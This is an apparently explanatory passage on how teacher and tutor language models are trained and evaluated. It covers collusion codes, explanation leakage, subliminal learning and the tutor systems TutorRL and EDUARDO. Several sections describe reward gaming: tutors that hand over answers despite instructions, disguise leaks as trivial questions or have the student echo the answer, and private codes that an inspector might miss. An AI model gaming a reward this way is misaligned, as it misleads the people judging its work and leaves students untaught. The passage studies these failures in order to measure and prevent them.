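Some models restrict the student further. In preference-based teaching, the student ranks all concepts in advance and picks the highest-ranked one that fits the examples. The post office student does this if it ranks thresholds from heaviest to lightest, and so does a museum visitor who prefers shorter opening hours.

No ranking produces the code for the mountain road. To read "spring" as {1,2}, the student must prefer {1,2} to {4,1}. By the same reasoning, it must prefer {4,1} to {3,4}, {3,4} to {2,3}, and {2,3} to {1,2}, so its preferences would form a cycle. A student with a ranking needs two examples here.

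In recursive teaching, the teacher sets aside the concepts with the shortest teaching sets, then repeats this with the concepts that remain. Once the single-battery concepts were set aside, the concept in which no parcel has a battery needed no example. In any finite class, the hardest concept needs the same number of examples under recursive teaching as under preference-based teaching.

The gap between these models and no-clash teaching can grow without limit. Simon (2022), in *Tournaments, Johnson Graphs, and NC-Teaching*, considers $n$ players who have all played one another without draws. Each player's concept consists of that player and everyone the player beat, and the teacher teaches it by showing that player. Of any two players, the winner isn't in the loser's concept, so the two concepts don't clash, and one example is always enough. But Simon proves that for some tournaments the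 number of examples needed under recursive teaching grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$. In no-clash teaching, the student already has the table of results, so the example only has to identify which player's concept is being taught.

A ranking is also a convention, since somebody has to decide that shorter opening hours come before longer ones. It may be a more natural convention, because many people prefer simpler explanations, but a student with a different ranking would still misread the lesson.

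### An open question about random examples

Theorists also want to know how no-clash teaching compares with learning from random examples. The number of random examples a student needs depends mainly on the *VC dimension*, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of items that the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because a single parcel can be either charged or exempt, but a lighter parcel can't be charged while a heavier one is exempt. For the mountain road it is 2.

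No known class has a no-clash dimension greater than its VC dimension. In *The No-Clash Teaching Dimension is Bounded by VC Dimension*, Liu and Li (2026) offered a proof that no finite class does. For a class of VC dimension $d$, they look for $d$ labels that fit only one concept, use them as that concept's lesson, remove the concept and repeat. Their argument requires such labels to exist in every round.

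That step fails for Warmuth's class, which has ten concepts over five items and a VC dimension of 2. Any two labels that fit one of its concepts also fit another, so the procedure can't start. The claim still holds for this class, because it has a set of two-example lessons without clashes. *On Collusion-Free Teaching in Planar Graphs* (Khazaliya and Kuske, October 2026) still described the general question as open. It proved the inequality for one family of concepts, each made up of a point and its direct neighbours in a network that can be drawn without crossing lines.

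### How training can start a code

Teacher and student don't have to agree on a code beforehand. In the example of the two lunches, the friend might be allowed to say only "apple" or "bread", perhaps because naming the cheese or the dates would give the answer away. By chance, the friend might say "apple" 55% of the time when there is cheese, and "bread" 55% of the time when there are dates.

In the pedagogical equations from the rectangle game, a student who knows these habits and hears "apple" gives the cheese lunch a probability of 0.55. The teacher then chooses words according to how strongly they lead the student to the right lunch. If $p$ is the probability of the favoured word, the new probability $p'$ satisfies

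$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha=2$, every round squares the odds, and a slight habit soon becomes a code:

| Round | $\alpha=2$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=2$, literal student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

With $\alpha=1$, the odds don't change. If the student is literal, no code develops, because both words are true of both lunches. Neither word works better, so nothing reinforces the teacher's habit.

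A code develops only if the friend's starting habit differs between the two lunches. If the friend says "apple" 55% of the time whatever is on the menu, the student learns nothing from the word. If the habit starts at 45% instead of 55%, the opposite code develops. Two training runs could therefore end with perfect scores but opposite meanings for "apple", and a student from one run would get nearly everything wrong when paired with the teacher from the other.

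The Goldman–Mathias criterion forbids this code, but a developer who rewards only accuracy hasn't imposed that criterion. A rule against leakage may even encourage codes. If the friend could say "cheese", they would have little reason to give "apple" a second meaning. A tutor that is rewarded when the student gives the answer, but isn't allowed to state it, has more use for a hint that only the student recognizes.

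The equations describe a student that adapts to its teacher, but many developers keep the student model fixed while the teacher trains. A fixed student can't learn a new code, so the teacher can only learn to exploit phrases that already influence the student's answers.

### Explanations that give away the answer

Plain leakage is easier to find in practice than a code. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied models that answer questions and explain their answers. A second model, the student, read the question and the explanation and tried to predict the first model's answer. Because the student still had the explanation during the test, it could copy the answer from it. For example, if the options include "exhaustion" and the explanation ends with "you are likely to be exhausted", the student can pick the answer almost without the question.

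To detect this, Hase and colleagues tested the student in three ways: with only the question, with only the explanation, and with both. They counted an explanation as leaking if the student could predict the answer from the explanation alone. They then calculated how much the explanation improved on the question alone, separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations, and gave the two groups equal weight:

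$$\mathrm{LAS}=\tfrac12\big(\text{average gain, leaking}\big)+\tfrac12\big(\text{average gain, non-leaking}\big)$$

On a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the adjustment moved the explanations with the highest student accuracy from first place to fourth:

| Source of the explanations | Student's accuracy | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| One model answers, then explains its answer | 92.3% | −1.3 |
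| People | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| A model explains every option, another chooses | 88.5% | 10.3 |
| A model explains, another answers | 82.2% | 3.8 |
| One model answers and explains separately | 81.1% | −7.1 |

A teacher rewarded for the student's accuracy would imitate the top row, even though that row's adjusted score can't be distinguished from zero. As an invented example, suppose 86% of explanations leak and raise the student's accuracy by 20 points, while the other 14% mislead the student and lower it by 22. The overall gain is about 14 points, but the adjusted score is −1.

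Leakage doesn't make an explanation bad, since a good explanation often makes the answer obvious. By the same test, about 85% of the human explanations for these questions leaked, as did about 97% in a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The adjusted score is meant to show whether an explanation also helps when it doesn't give the answer away.

*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) warns that weighting leaking and non-leaking explanations equally can fail when leakage is very common. If 97% of 1,000 explanations leak, the remaining 30 decide half the score. The test could also count a code as real help. If "Hello" means the first option listed, a student who sees only the explanation doesn't know which option comes first, so the test might classify the explanation as non-leaking.

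People's ratings don't guard against these codes. Crowdworkers rated 200 examples from each task, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the student model could get the answer from the explanation alone. Their ratings didn't correlate well with the adjusted score.

Hase and colleagues also trained explainers by rewarding them when the student succeeded with both the question and the explanation, and penalizing them when it succeeded with the explanation alone. For the method in the top row, one version of this training reduced leakage from 86% to 75% and raised the adjusted score from −1.3 to 3.1. That increase was not statistically significant, and only one of the four score changes this version produced across methods and tasks was. A version that used reinforcement learning was unstable and lowered the same method's score to −9.2. Leakage can therefore be penalized, but these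 results don't show that doing so reliably produces better explanations.

### Giving away the key instead of the answers

Testing the student on new questions prevents it from copying individual answers, but a lesson can still leak information that applies to every question. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked language models, acting as students, to predict how a classifier would label new texts, such as which profession it would assign to a short biography. The students received explanations of the classifier beforehand but none for the test texts.

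When the class names were visible, the explanations made little difference. For "dentist", one method gave the useful keywords "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth", while another gave "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against the class. Students scored 71.2% with either method on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, because they could largely classify the texts without learning anything about the classifier. Even with no explanations or examples, students scored above 70% on several datasets. The classifier mislabelled half of the test texts, so a student who always gave the true label would have scored only 50%. To score above 70%, students must have made many of the same mistakes as the classifier.

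The researchers replaced the class names with "Class_0", "Class_1" and so on to stop students from relying on what they already knew. They then added a deliberately empty explanation that only matched each class to a concept, such as Class_0 to "surgeon". This explanation beat every other concept-based method in the comparison. It had taught the student what the labels meant, so the student could go back to classifying the texts itself.

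A teacher rewarded on this test would learn to send the key to the answer sheet, and new questions wouldn't expose this because the same key works for all of them. Poché and colleagues note that banning the class names isn't enough, since synonyms would reveal the same thing. They recommend always comparing a proposed method with an explanation that only names the classes. They also recommend testing students on more of the classifier's mistakes, which are harder to predict from knowledge of the subject and require more knowledge of the classifier.

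*Evaluating Explanations* (2020) describes a more extreme case, in which a student is tested on predicting a classifier's outputs and the classifier could earn a perfect score by sending the student all its internal weights. The paper proposes allowing only explanations in a form people can understand, and using students built differently from the teacher so that they can't copy its weights. Both remedies also make private codes harder to use, though a code made of ordinary words would still satisfy the rule about form.

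Optimizing explanations for a student's success doesn't always make them worse. In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) adjusted explanations so that students would better predict a model's answers on examples that came without explanations. These students predicted the answers significantly more accurately than students trained with earlier methods. Judging by human annotations and a user study, the explanations were also closer to how people would explain the same decisions. It probably helped that the students had no explanations to copy answers from when predicting.

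### A teacher model that repeated the solution

The clearest case of reward training going wrong comes from the AI company Sakana AI. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, a teacher model receives a mathematics or programming problem together with its solution and writes an explanation. A small, fixed student model reads the problem and the explanation, and the teacher earns

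$$r=r^{\mathrm{SS}}-\lambda\,r^{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $r^{\mathrm{SS}}$ is the reward for making the correct solution probable to the student, and $r^{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the penalty for steps the student would not have expected. Both terms combine an average over all words with extra weight for the worst one.

The researchers also trained a teacher with $\lambda=0$, so that only the probability of the solution counted. This teacher learned to repeat the solution in place of an explanation, because language models tend to consider text more probable when they have just read it. The researchers then trained new students on explanations from each teacher for about 17,000 problems and tested them alone on other problems:

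| Student's training | 500 competition mathematics problems | Average over three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 39.2% |
| Lessons from the teacher with $\lambda=0$ | 63.8% | 34.1% |
| Lessons from the teacher with the full reward | 82.8% | 49.5% |

The teacher rewarded only for its students' success during the lesson left them worse off than if they had had no lesson. The reward couldn't reflect this harm because it was calculated while the students could still see the teacher's explanation. The harm appeared only when they tried new problems without the teacher's explanations.

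The full reward prevented this shortcut, and the lessons produced with it don't seem to depend on a private code. After training on these lessons, a student model more than four times as large as the one that supplied the reward improved from 53.2% to 73.2% on the same three tests. But both students belong to the Qwen family, so this result doesn't fully test whether the lessons work for an unrelated model.

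The penalty for surprising words would not catch every code. Suppose the solution is one of a million equally likely numbers. If the teacher writes it down without warning, it surprises the student by about 20 bits at a single step. The teacher could instead encode the number in 20 choices between two equally natural phrasings, such as "so" and "therefore", each carrying one bit. For explanations of the same length, the average penalty is the same, but the penalty for the worst step falls from 20 bits to one. The student was fixed, so it could not learn such a code. It could learn to read one if it were trained together with the teacher, which the paper suggests as a next step.

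### Cats in lists of numbers

A lesson can also affect a student model in ways unrelated to its apparent subject. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who instructed a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and then had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They trained a student model on these lists, which never mentioned cats. The student sometimes picked up the obsession, naming the cat as its favourite animal and producing responses like "Purrfect!"

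Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. They found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and also in a small open model, chiefly when teacher and student started from the same base model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves computing resources by adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains customers' models. How widely the effect occurs is therefore uncertain.

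Nobody rewarded the teacher for passing on its preference for cats, so reward does not explain this effect. Still, nobody could have told from reading the lists what the student would learn. If a teacher's reward depended on a student trained on its output, training could strengthen similar effects, and an inspector who read only the lessons might miss them.

### What carries over to people

A person doesn't share the teacher's weights, so there is little reason to expect a list of numbers to give them a preference for cats. A person probably wouldn't understand a code that a tutor developed with a student model either. Hase and colleagues found signs of this when three of them took the student's place for 600 examples. People were better at predicting people's answers from their explanations, and models were better at predicting models' answers, by 12.8 percentage points on average. Some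 of that gap may come from practice, since the student model had trained on the task and the researchers had not.

Giving away the answer works with human students as well as simulated ones, because anyone can read an answer. Hints that people already understand also work with both. The children who changed their answers when a knowledgeable adult repeated the question didn't need to agree on a code first. A tutor could discover that asking "Are you sure?" after every wrong answer raises simulated students' scores, and the same trick would work in a classroom.

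People also develop new conventions when they keep working with the same partner. In a 1986 experiment, Herbert Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs had pairs of people match abstract figures over several rounds, with one person describing each figure and the other finding it. One person first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, but soon shortened this to "the ice skater". This name is far more transparent than "apple" for cheese, because it still describes the figure, but it is harder for a newcomer to use than the first, longer description.

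A tutor could develop such conventions through reward if it kept learning from the same human students' scores, but not if its training ended before it met its first human student. Some of the shorthand might be useful to both tutor and students. An examiner could find out how much the scores depend on this shorthand by having another person reword the lessons, or by giving the lessons to students who have never worked with that tutor.

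## A tutor rewarded when the student solves the tutored problem

Sakana AI's teacher wrote one explanation for a student that never replied. Tutors usually hold a conversation, so they can find out what the student is thinking before deciding how much to say. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to tutor mathematics through conversation, and later papers call it TutorRL. For the test, the student answers the same problem it has just discussed with the tutor, and it can still read the whole conversation.

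### One round of training

The tutor starts as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small chat model with 7 billion parameters. The student is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, another small model, which is not trained. The 10,000 training problems each have a single numerical answer. Without help, the student solves each problem between 1% and 60% of the time, with an average of about 25%. The tutor sees the problem but not the solution, and would itself get about 66% of the problems right.

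The student opens about half of the conversations with an attempt at the problem, and the tutor opens the rest. Each conversation lasts at most 16 turns. The tutor is instructed not to reveal the answer, and the student is instructed to let the teacher guide it because a test will follow. Afterwards, the student writes eight complete solutions. The solve rate is the share of these that reach the right answer.

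A third model then judges the teaching. It decides whether the tutor gave away too much, and whether the tutor kept its messages short and natural and left most of the talking to the student. It answers each of these two questions twice, and a single rejection deducts a penalty $\lambda$ from the reward:

$$r=\text{solve rate}-\lambda\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{at least one rejection}]$$

The tutor holds eight separate conversations about each problem, and the training algorithm, GRPO, compares each conversation's reward with the average of the eight. It then makes the tutor's words from above-average conversations more probable and its words from below-average ones less probable.

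A run took about two days on four graphics processors, cost roughly $400 and got through only about a fifth of the training problems.

### What the tutor learned

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the tutors on 500 other problems and used a model from a different family to judge leakage:

| Training | Gain in solve rate, in points | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 29.3% |
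| $\lambda=0$ | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| $\lambda=0.5$ | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| $\lambda=0.75$ | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| $\lambda=1$ | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| $\lambda=1.25$ | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| $\lambda=1.5$ | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Strict version: any rejection scores −1 | 12.6 | 5.3% |
| Judge's verdicts only, no reward for the solve rate | 7.6 | 3.4% |

Rewarding accuracy alone tripled the leakage, even though the tutor's instructions still forbade it. In one conversation, the student had to add up all the solutions of an equation. The tutor trained with $\lambda=0$ worked through every case in its first message and finished with the total, so the student only had to copy it.

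With $\lambda=0.75$ the tutor kept more than two thirds of the gain and leaked in about one conversation in ten, so the penalty works, at least with this student and this judge. The remaining gain doesn't show that the student understood anything, because the student answers with every hint and its own intermediate results in view. A series of small questions can put the whole solution in the conversation. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that measuring real learning would take a delayed test of whether the student can transfer what it learned.

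One of the paper's own examples shows how hard it can be to recognize good guidance. In the problem, someone means to square a number on a calculator but presses the square root key and gets 9, and the student must find what the answer should have been. The number was 81, so the correct answer is 81², or 6,561. The tutor trained with $\lambda=0.75$ gets the student to work out that 9² is 81. It then announces that 81 is the correct answer, adds that "we're not giving the answer away", and congratulates the student for repeating it. The paper presents this conversation as an example of good teaching. The tutor's messages are short and full of questions, but it gave away an incorrect answer.

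### When telling pays

A simple model shows how large the penalty has to be. Suppose the judge always rejects a tutor that tells and never rejects one that guides. If telling always leads to a correct answer, it earns $1-\lambda$. If guiding leads to a correct answer with probability $q$, it earns $q$ on average. Telling therefore pays whenever

$$\lambda<1-q$$

If guiding works 60% of the time, training favours it only when the penalty for telling is above 0.4. At $\lambda=0.3$, for instance, telling earns 0.7 and guiding earns 0.6, so training still favours telling. Once the penalty is above 0.4, raising it further shouldn't change anything.

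In the measured results, giving away the solution often failed to get the student to the right answer. The tutor trained with $\lambda=0$ gave away its solution in nine out of ten conversations, yet the student's solve rate reached only about 60%, partly because a tutor of this size gets many of the problems wrong. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model without this training, raised the solve rate by 39.3 points while giving away the solution in 46.6% of conversations, so a more capable tutor can apparently help the student more while giving away the solution less often.

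If telling succeeds with probability $p$, it earns more reward than guiding only when $\lambda$ is below $p-q$. The student solved about 36% of the problems after talking to the untrained tutor and about 50% after talking to the one trained with $\lambda=0.75$. If these figures are rough values for $q$, the threshold is between 0.1 and 0.25, which fits the sharp fall in leakage by $\lambda=0.5$. But these are averages, and on a problem where guiding hardly ever works, telling may still earn more, even with a penalty of 0.5.

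Differences between problems can't explain the leakage at the highest penalties. When $\lambda$ is above 1, a tutor that tells ends up with less than zero even if the student always succeeds, so the simple model predicts no leakage at all. The tutor trained with $\lambda=1.25$ still leaked in 15.1% of conversations. The judge's mistakes may be part of the reason. Suppose it rejects telling with probability $d$ and wrongly rejects guiding with probability $f$. Telling then pays when

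$$\lambda<\frac{p-q}{d-f}$$

With $p=1$, $q=0.6$, $d=0.8$ and $f=0.2$, the threshold rises from 0.4 to about 0.67. If the judge can hardly tell the two apart, no reasonable penalty is large enough. A tutor can also lower $d$ by disguising its leaks. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues observed that tutors trained with low penalties sometimes asked for trivial last steps, such as "2+3=?".

The training was also short, and the test judge may have counted as leaks some conversations that the training judge had accepted. Chance probably contributed, since leakage rose from $\lambda=0.75$ to $\lambda=1$ even though the penalty increased.

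GRPO compares eight conversations about the same problem, so a penalty that all eight incur cancels out. A tutor that always leaked the answer would therefore never learn from the penalty to stop. The untrained tutor leaked the answer in only 29.3% of conversations, so most groups probably included conversations with and without leaks. Once all eight conversations pass the judge, their rewards differ only by solve rate, which may be why even the tutor trained with $\lambda=1.5$ remained quite helpful.

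### Pleasing the judge

The tutor in the last row of the table got no reward for the student's success. It hardly ever gave away a solution, but it raised the solve rate by only 7.6 points, less than the untrained model did. The strict version, which was rewarded for the solve rate, raised it by 12.6 points, or 20.5 when the tutor could first plan in notes that the student didn't see. So rewarding accuracy did more than teach the tutor to leak solutions.

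Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, also rewarded a tutor for a judge's ratings instead of the student's success, but their judge rated much more, covering eight qualities of the whole conversation, including accuracy, control of leakage, adaptation to the student and emotional support. If the tutor left the job unfinished, every rating became zero, so it couldn't score well by withholding the answer forever. Before the reward training, the tutor had learned to imitate conversations in which another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, did the teaching. Over the two stages together, its score for leakage control rose from 41.1 to 76.5 out of 100, and its average over all eight qualities from 69.1 to 84.2. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.4 on leakage control with only an instruction to teach by asking questions.

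Another model read the conversations and assigned these scores. They are evidence that the tutor behaves more as the rating scheme recommends, but they don't measure whether its students can do more afterwards.

### Rewarding the next reply

A developer can also reward the tutor before the problem is solved, based on whether the student's next reply is likely to be correct. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor this way in *Training LLM-Based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*. They started with conversations about arithmetic word problems, with crowd workers playing the tutors and GPT-3.5 playing the students. For each tutor turn, they collected four possible replies, one from the human tutor and three from language models.

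One model predicted how likely the student was to answer correctly after each possible tutor message. GPT-4o rated the same messages against a list of good teaching practices, such as pointing out the mistake and withholding the final answer. The researchers weighted the two scores equally and trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer the higher-scoring message whenever the combined scores of two messages clearly differed.

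The predicted chance of a correct reply was 65% for the trained tutor, 49% for GPT-4o and 45% for the human tutors. GPT-4o rated the trained tutor's teaching almost the same as its own.

The trained tutor raised the student's predicted success mainly by asking smaller questions. In one problem, Chloe buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 per half dozen, and the student confused her income with her profit. The human tutor pointed out the mistake and told the student to try again (33% predicted success). GPT-4o worked out the profit on half a dozen and asked for the total (59%). The trained tutor asked, "how much is $50 divided by 2?" (84%).

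With this reward, the tutor chooses the questions it is scored on. Breaking a problem into manageable steps is often good teaching, but the tutor gets the same reward for a step the student could have done anyway. Over a conversation, the student might answer every question correctly without ever deciding what to calculate next. Scarlatos and colleagues found that most of the tutor's questions asked for more than simple arithmetic, perhaps because GPT-4o's ratings kept the tutor from making them too easy.

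The evidence that students would do better is weak. No real students were tutored, and the same model supplied both the rewards and the final scores. Two university students ranked the trained tutor's messages as most likely to lead to a correct answer, but their rankings barely agreed (the correlation was 0.06, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

The chess tutors in *StudentSim* are rewarded similarly, based on the move the simulated student plays after reading the advice. A tutor could easily earn this reward by naming the best move.

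### Students who want the answer

TutorRL's simulated student was instructed to cooperate, but a real student with homework due may just want the answer. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (Kadir, 2026) cites evidence from deployed courses that students try to extract answers.

Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026), in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, measured how well tutors hold out. They used 240 school mathematics problems, gave each tutor the solution and told it not to reveal it. Simulated students then tried to get it in several ways:

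| Student | Leakage, untrained model | Leakage, TutorRL |
|---|---|---|
| A model prompted to extract the answer | 14% | 17% |
| A fixed set of demands and excuses | 75% | 75% |
| A model trained to extract answers | 82% | 83% |

TutorRL's training gave it no lasting resistance. Under the fixed demands it gave in after 7.8 turns on average, compared with 5.5 for the untrained model. The low figures in the first row are misleading because the prompted students often stopped playing their role and solved the problem themselves, in 61% of conversations with the untrained model and 66% of those with TutorRL. A developer who tested a tutor only with such students would badly overestimate its resistance.

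A plausible explanation is that a cooperative student seldom begs for the answer, so training rarely rewarded the tutor for refusing. TutorRL had also trained without the solution, so having it may have made leaking easier. But pressure from the student doesn't fully explain the leaking. Macina and colleagues later found that TutorRL gave away the solution in 83% of conversations with a student that made no attempt to extract answers, compared with 93% for its untrained base model.

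Another defence is to check each reply before the student sees it. Zhao and colleagues added one model to detect leaked answers and another to rewrite the replies that contained them. Against the student trained to extract answers, this cut leakage from 70% to 4% for a tutor with 32 billion parameters, but only from 82% to 61% for one with 7 billion. The rewriter has to remove the answer and still produce a useful hint, which seems to be too hard for the smaller model.

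Kadir used a filter to replace suspicious replies with prepared ones. Without the filter, a tutor based on Gemini 3.5 gave 599 replies, and a panel of three judge models flagged 181 of them as leaks by majority vote. With the strict filter, the panel flagged none, but the filter had replaced 581 of the 599 replies, so students would have received mostly stock phrases. The helpfulness rating fell from 1.92 to 1.30 on a scale from 1 to 2.

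In a second experiment with 480 attempts to extract answers, a version of the filter reduced flagged leaks from 42 to 8, with a smaller loss of helpfulness. Three people rated a sample of the replies before and after filtering, and by their majority vote, leaks fell from 32 of 117 to 16 of 119. The panel of models had caught only about a tenth of the replies that most of the human raters considered leaks, so its count of zero in the first experiment doesn't mean nothing leaked.

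### When telling is good teaching

All these measures treat a full solution as a failure, but teachers often show students full solutions. Kadir notes that the same text can be a leak in one lesson and a proper worked solution in another. Kadir's filter therefore lets an instructor authorize the answer to a particular problem, while a student's claim to have permission has no effect.

Educational researchers call the choice between giving and withholding help the assistance dilemma. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* describes it as a central dispute between supporters of direct instruction and supporters of discovery learning. It argues that neither side is right in general, because the best amount of help depends on the lesson's goal and on what the student already knows.

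The evidence is mixed. VanLehn et al. (2007) describe a 1975 study by Wood and Middleton in which young children learned to assemble a puzzle. Children learned most from tutors who gave them just enough information to take the next step. Three tutors relied almost entirely on showing the child the complete assembly and then asking the child to repeat it, an approach Wood and Middleton called "disastrous".

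In mathematics, however, students often benefit from worked examples, problems with the full solution written out. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) combined 55 studies, from elementary school to college, and found an average improvement of 0.48 standard deviations. The examples helped both when students were first learning a skill and when they were practising it, but they helped less when teachers also prompted students to explain the solutions to themselves. A rule that the student must always do the reasoning would therefore exclude some effective lessons.

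A tutor with a fixed penalty for telling can still treat students differently. Suppose $\lambda=0.5$, telling always works, and guiding works 80% of the time with one student and 10% of the time with another. The tutor earns more reward by guiding the first student (0.8 against 0.5) and telling the second (0.5 against 0.1). The student who can't get started receives more help, which looks like sensible teaching, but the tutor would do the same if that student learned nothing and copied the answer.

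The reward also undervalues worked examples. In another invented case, the tutor can solve a similar problem in full and leave the tested one to the student, which raises the student's chance of success to 70% on both the tested problem and others like it. Giving away the tested solution raises the chance to 100% on that problem but only to 30% on the others. Without a penalty, the tutor earns 0.3 more by giving the solution away, although the worked example teaches far more. With a penalty above 0.3, the worked example earns more, provided the judge doesn't reject it too. Setting the penalty well would require knowing how much each lesson helps with other problems, and testing the student on the tutored problem with the conversation in view doesn't measure that.

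## A tutor rewarded on a new problem with its own words hidden

TutorRL tested its student on the problem it had just discussed, with the whole conversation still visible, so the student could copy the answer. In EDUARDO, a training recipe from Macina and colleagues, the student must solve a different problem without seeing anything the tutor wrote. The student is again Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with fixed weights. The tutors are Qwen models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, and they see the problem but not its solution.

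### A test with only the student's notes

One problem is to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, which is 53. After discussing it with the tutor, the student has to find the sum for 34,034, which is 50. The same method solves both problems, but remembering 53 doesn't help with the second.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote these variants by changing the numbers or the story while keeping the structure of the solution. It then solved each variant without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers kept the variant only if its answer matched. They also rejected variants that were much easier or harder than the original. This left 8,671 pairs of problems. Without help, the student solves an average of 29% of the originals and 28% of the variants.

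During the test, the student still has the conversation, but the word "(hidden)" replaces each of the tutor's messages. The student can use its own messages as notes.

The student's weights never change, so it can learn only through its notes. If the researchers hid the notes as well as the teacher's words, it would solve the variant no more often than before the lesson. The test therefore measures how useful the notes are for a similar problem. It covers two parts of the working definition of understanding, since the question is new and the teacher's words are gone. It can't measure the effect of delay, because a model with fixed weights neither remembers nor forgets the lesson.

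The student attempts the variant 16 times without a lesson and 16 times after one. If $p_{\text{pre}}$ and $p_{\text{post}}$ are the shares it gets right, the gain is

$$g=\frac{p_{\text{post}}-p_{\text{pre}}}{1-p_{\text{pre}}}$$

A student that improves from 0.40 to 0.55 has gained 0.15 of the 0.60 it could have gained, so $g=0.25$. Improving from 0.10 to 0.325 also gives 0.25, so the tutor can get the same reward on hard problems as on easy ones. If the student gets worse, the reward is the change in accuracy, without dividing, such as −0.10 for a drop from 0.40 to 0.30.

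A positive gain counts for less when messages are long. Each message can have up to 150 tokens (the word pieces that language models read and write) without a deduction. If every message had 300, the gain would count for half. A similar rule limits the tutor's reasoning, which the student never sees.

### Two gates

Hiding the tutor's words leaves a loophole, because the tutor can get the student to write them down. During development, Macina and colleagues saw tutors state the answer and ask the student to repeat it, a tactic the researchers call "answer-echo laundering". The repeated words count as the student's own, so they stay visible during the test.

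The recipe therefore adds two pass-or-fail gates. For each gate, a judge model reads the conversation three times and the majority verdict decides. The first gate mainly checks correctness. A tutor fails it by saying something false, confirming a wrong step or leaving a student's mistake uncorrected. It also fails if it has the student recite what it has just said. TutorRL's tutor, which congratulated its student on the wrong answer 81, would have failed this gate.

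The second gate forbids handing over the solution. The tutor fails if it states the final answer first, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or lays out a plan that leaves only arithmetic. Phrasing a hint as a question makes no difference, so "What do you get when you factor out x?" counts as telling the student to factor out x.

A tutor that fails either gate gets −0.2, however much the student gained. Macina and colleagues used this penalty for tutors of every size, whereas TutorRL's penalty had to be large enough to outweigh the advantage of telling. Telling should bring no advantage on a new problem. Suppose telling and guiding both lead to a gain of 0.24, and the judge rejects telling with probability $d$ and guiding with probability $f$. Guiding then earns $0.44(d-f)$ more on average, so it is the better choice whenever the judge rejects telling more often than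 guiding.

### Telling that costs nothing

Would the new test have been enough without the penalty for telling? Macina and colleagues trained the tutor with 4 billion parameters once with the full recipe and three more times, each time with one part missing. They tested each version on 494 other problems. A separate model, trained to judge teaching, also compared the tutors' replies with those of human teachers at the same points in recorded conversations.

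| Version | Gain on the new problem | Conversations that handed over the solution | Replies preferred to the human teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Without the new problem (tested on the tutored one) | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Without masking (tutor's words visible) | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |

The gain is nearly the same in every row. Without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution about twice as often, but its student did almost as well on the new problem. This student apparently benefits about as much from notes it copied as from notes it worked out itself.

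Training only compares conversations about the same problem, so it doesn't discourage the tutor from telling when telling and guiding both earn about 0.24. Language models also start out inclined to tell, because their earlier training mostly rewarded direct answers. The new test no longer rewarded telling more than guiding, but only the gates discouraged it.

The third row shows that the gates work less well when telling the student the answer raises the tutor's reward. If the test repeats the tutored problem, a student that has written down the answer can use it again, even with the tutor's words hidden. The gain then rewards telling while the gates discourage it, which probably explains why handover rose to 47%.

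The 13% in the last row looks oddly low, since the student could read the tutor's solution during that test and one would expect more telling, if anything. Macina and colleagues warn that the figure is unreliable. In that run, the tutor's private reasoning used up its whole allowance in 27% of turns, so the student received an empty message, which couldn't give away a solution. Also, 40% of the conversations ran out of space before they had finished.

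The full recipe still left handover at 31%, for reasons that are less clear. One possible reason is that Qwen3.6-27B judged the conversations during training and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged them afterwards, and the two may differ on what counts as handover. The largest tutor handed over the solution in only 9% of conversations, the same rate as the model it started from. Training greatly reduced handover only for the tutor with 14 billion parameters, from 98% to 32%.

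### A student that gains from almost any tutor

The same test can be given to tutors that never trained on it:

| Tutor | Gain on the new problem | Conversations that handed over the solution |
|---|---|---|
| TutorRL's base model | 0.14 | 93% |
| TutorRL | 0.13 | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 0.19 | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.21 | 5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | 0.22 | 9% |
| The same model after EDUARDO training | 0.29 | 9% |

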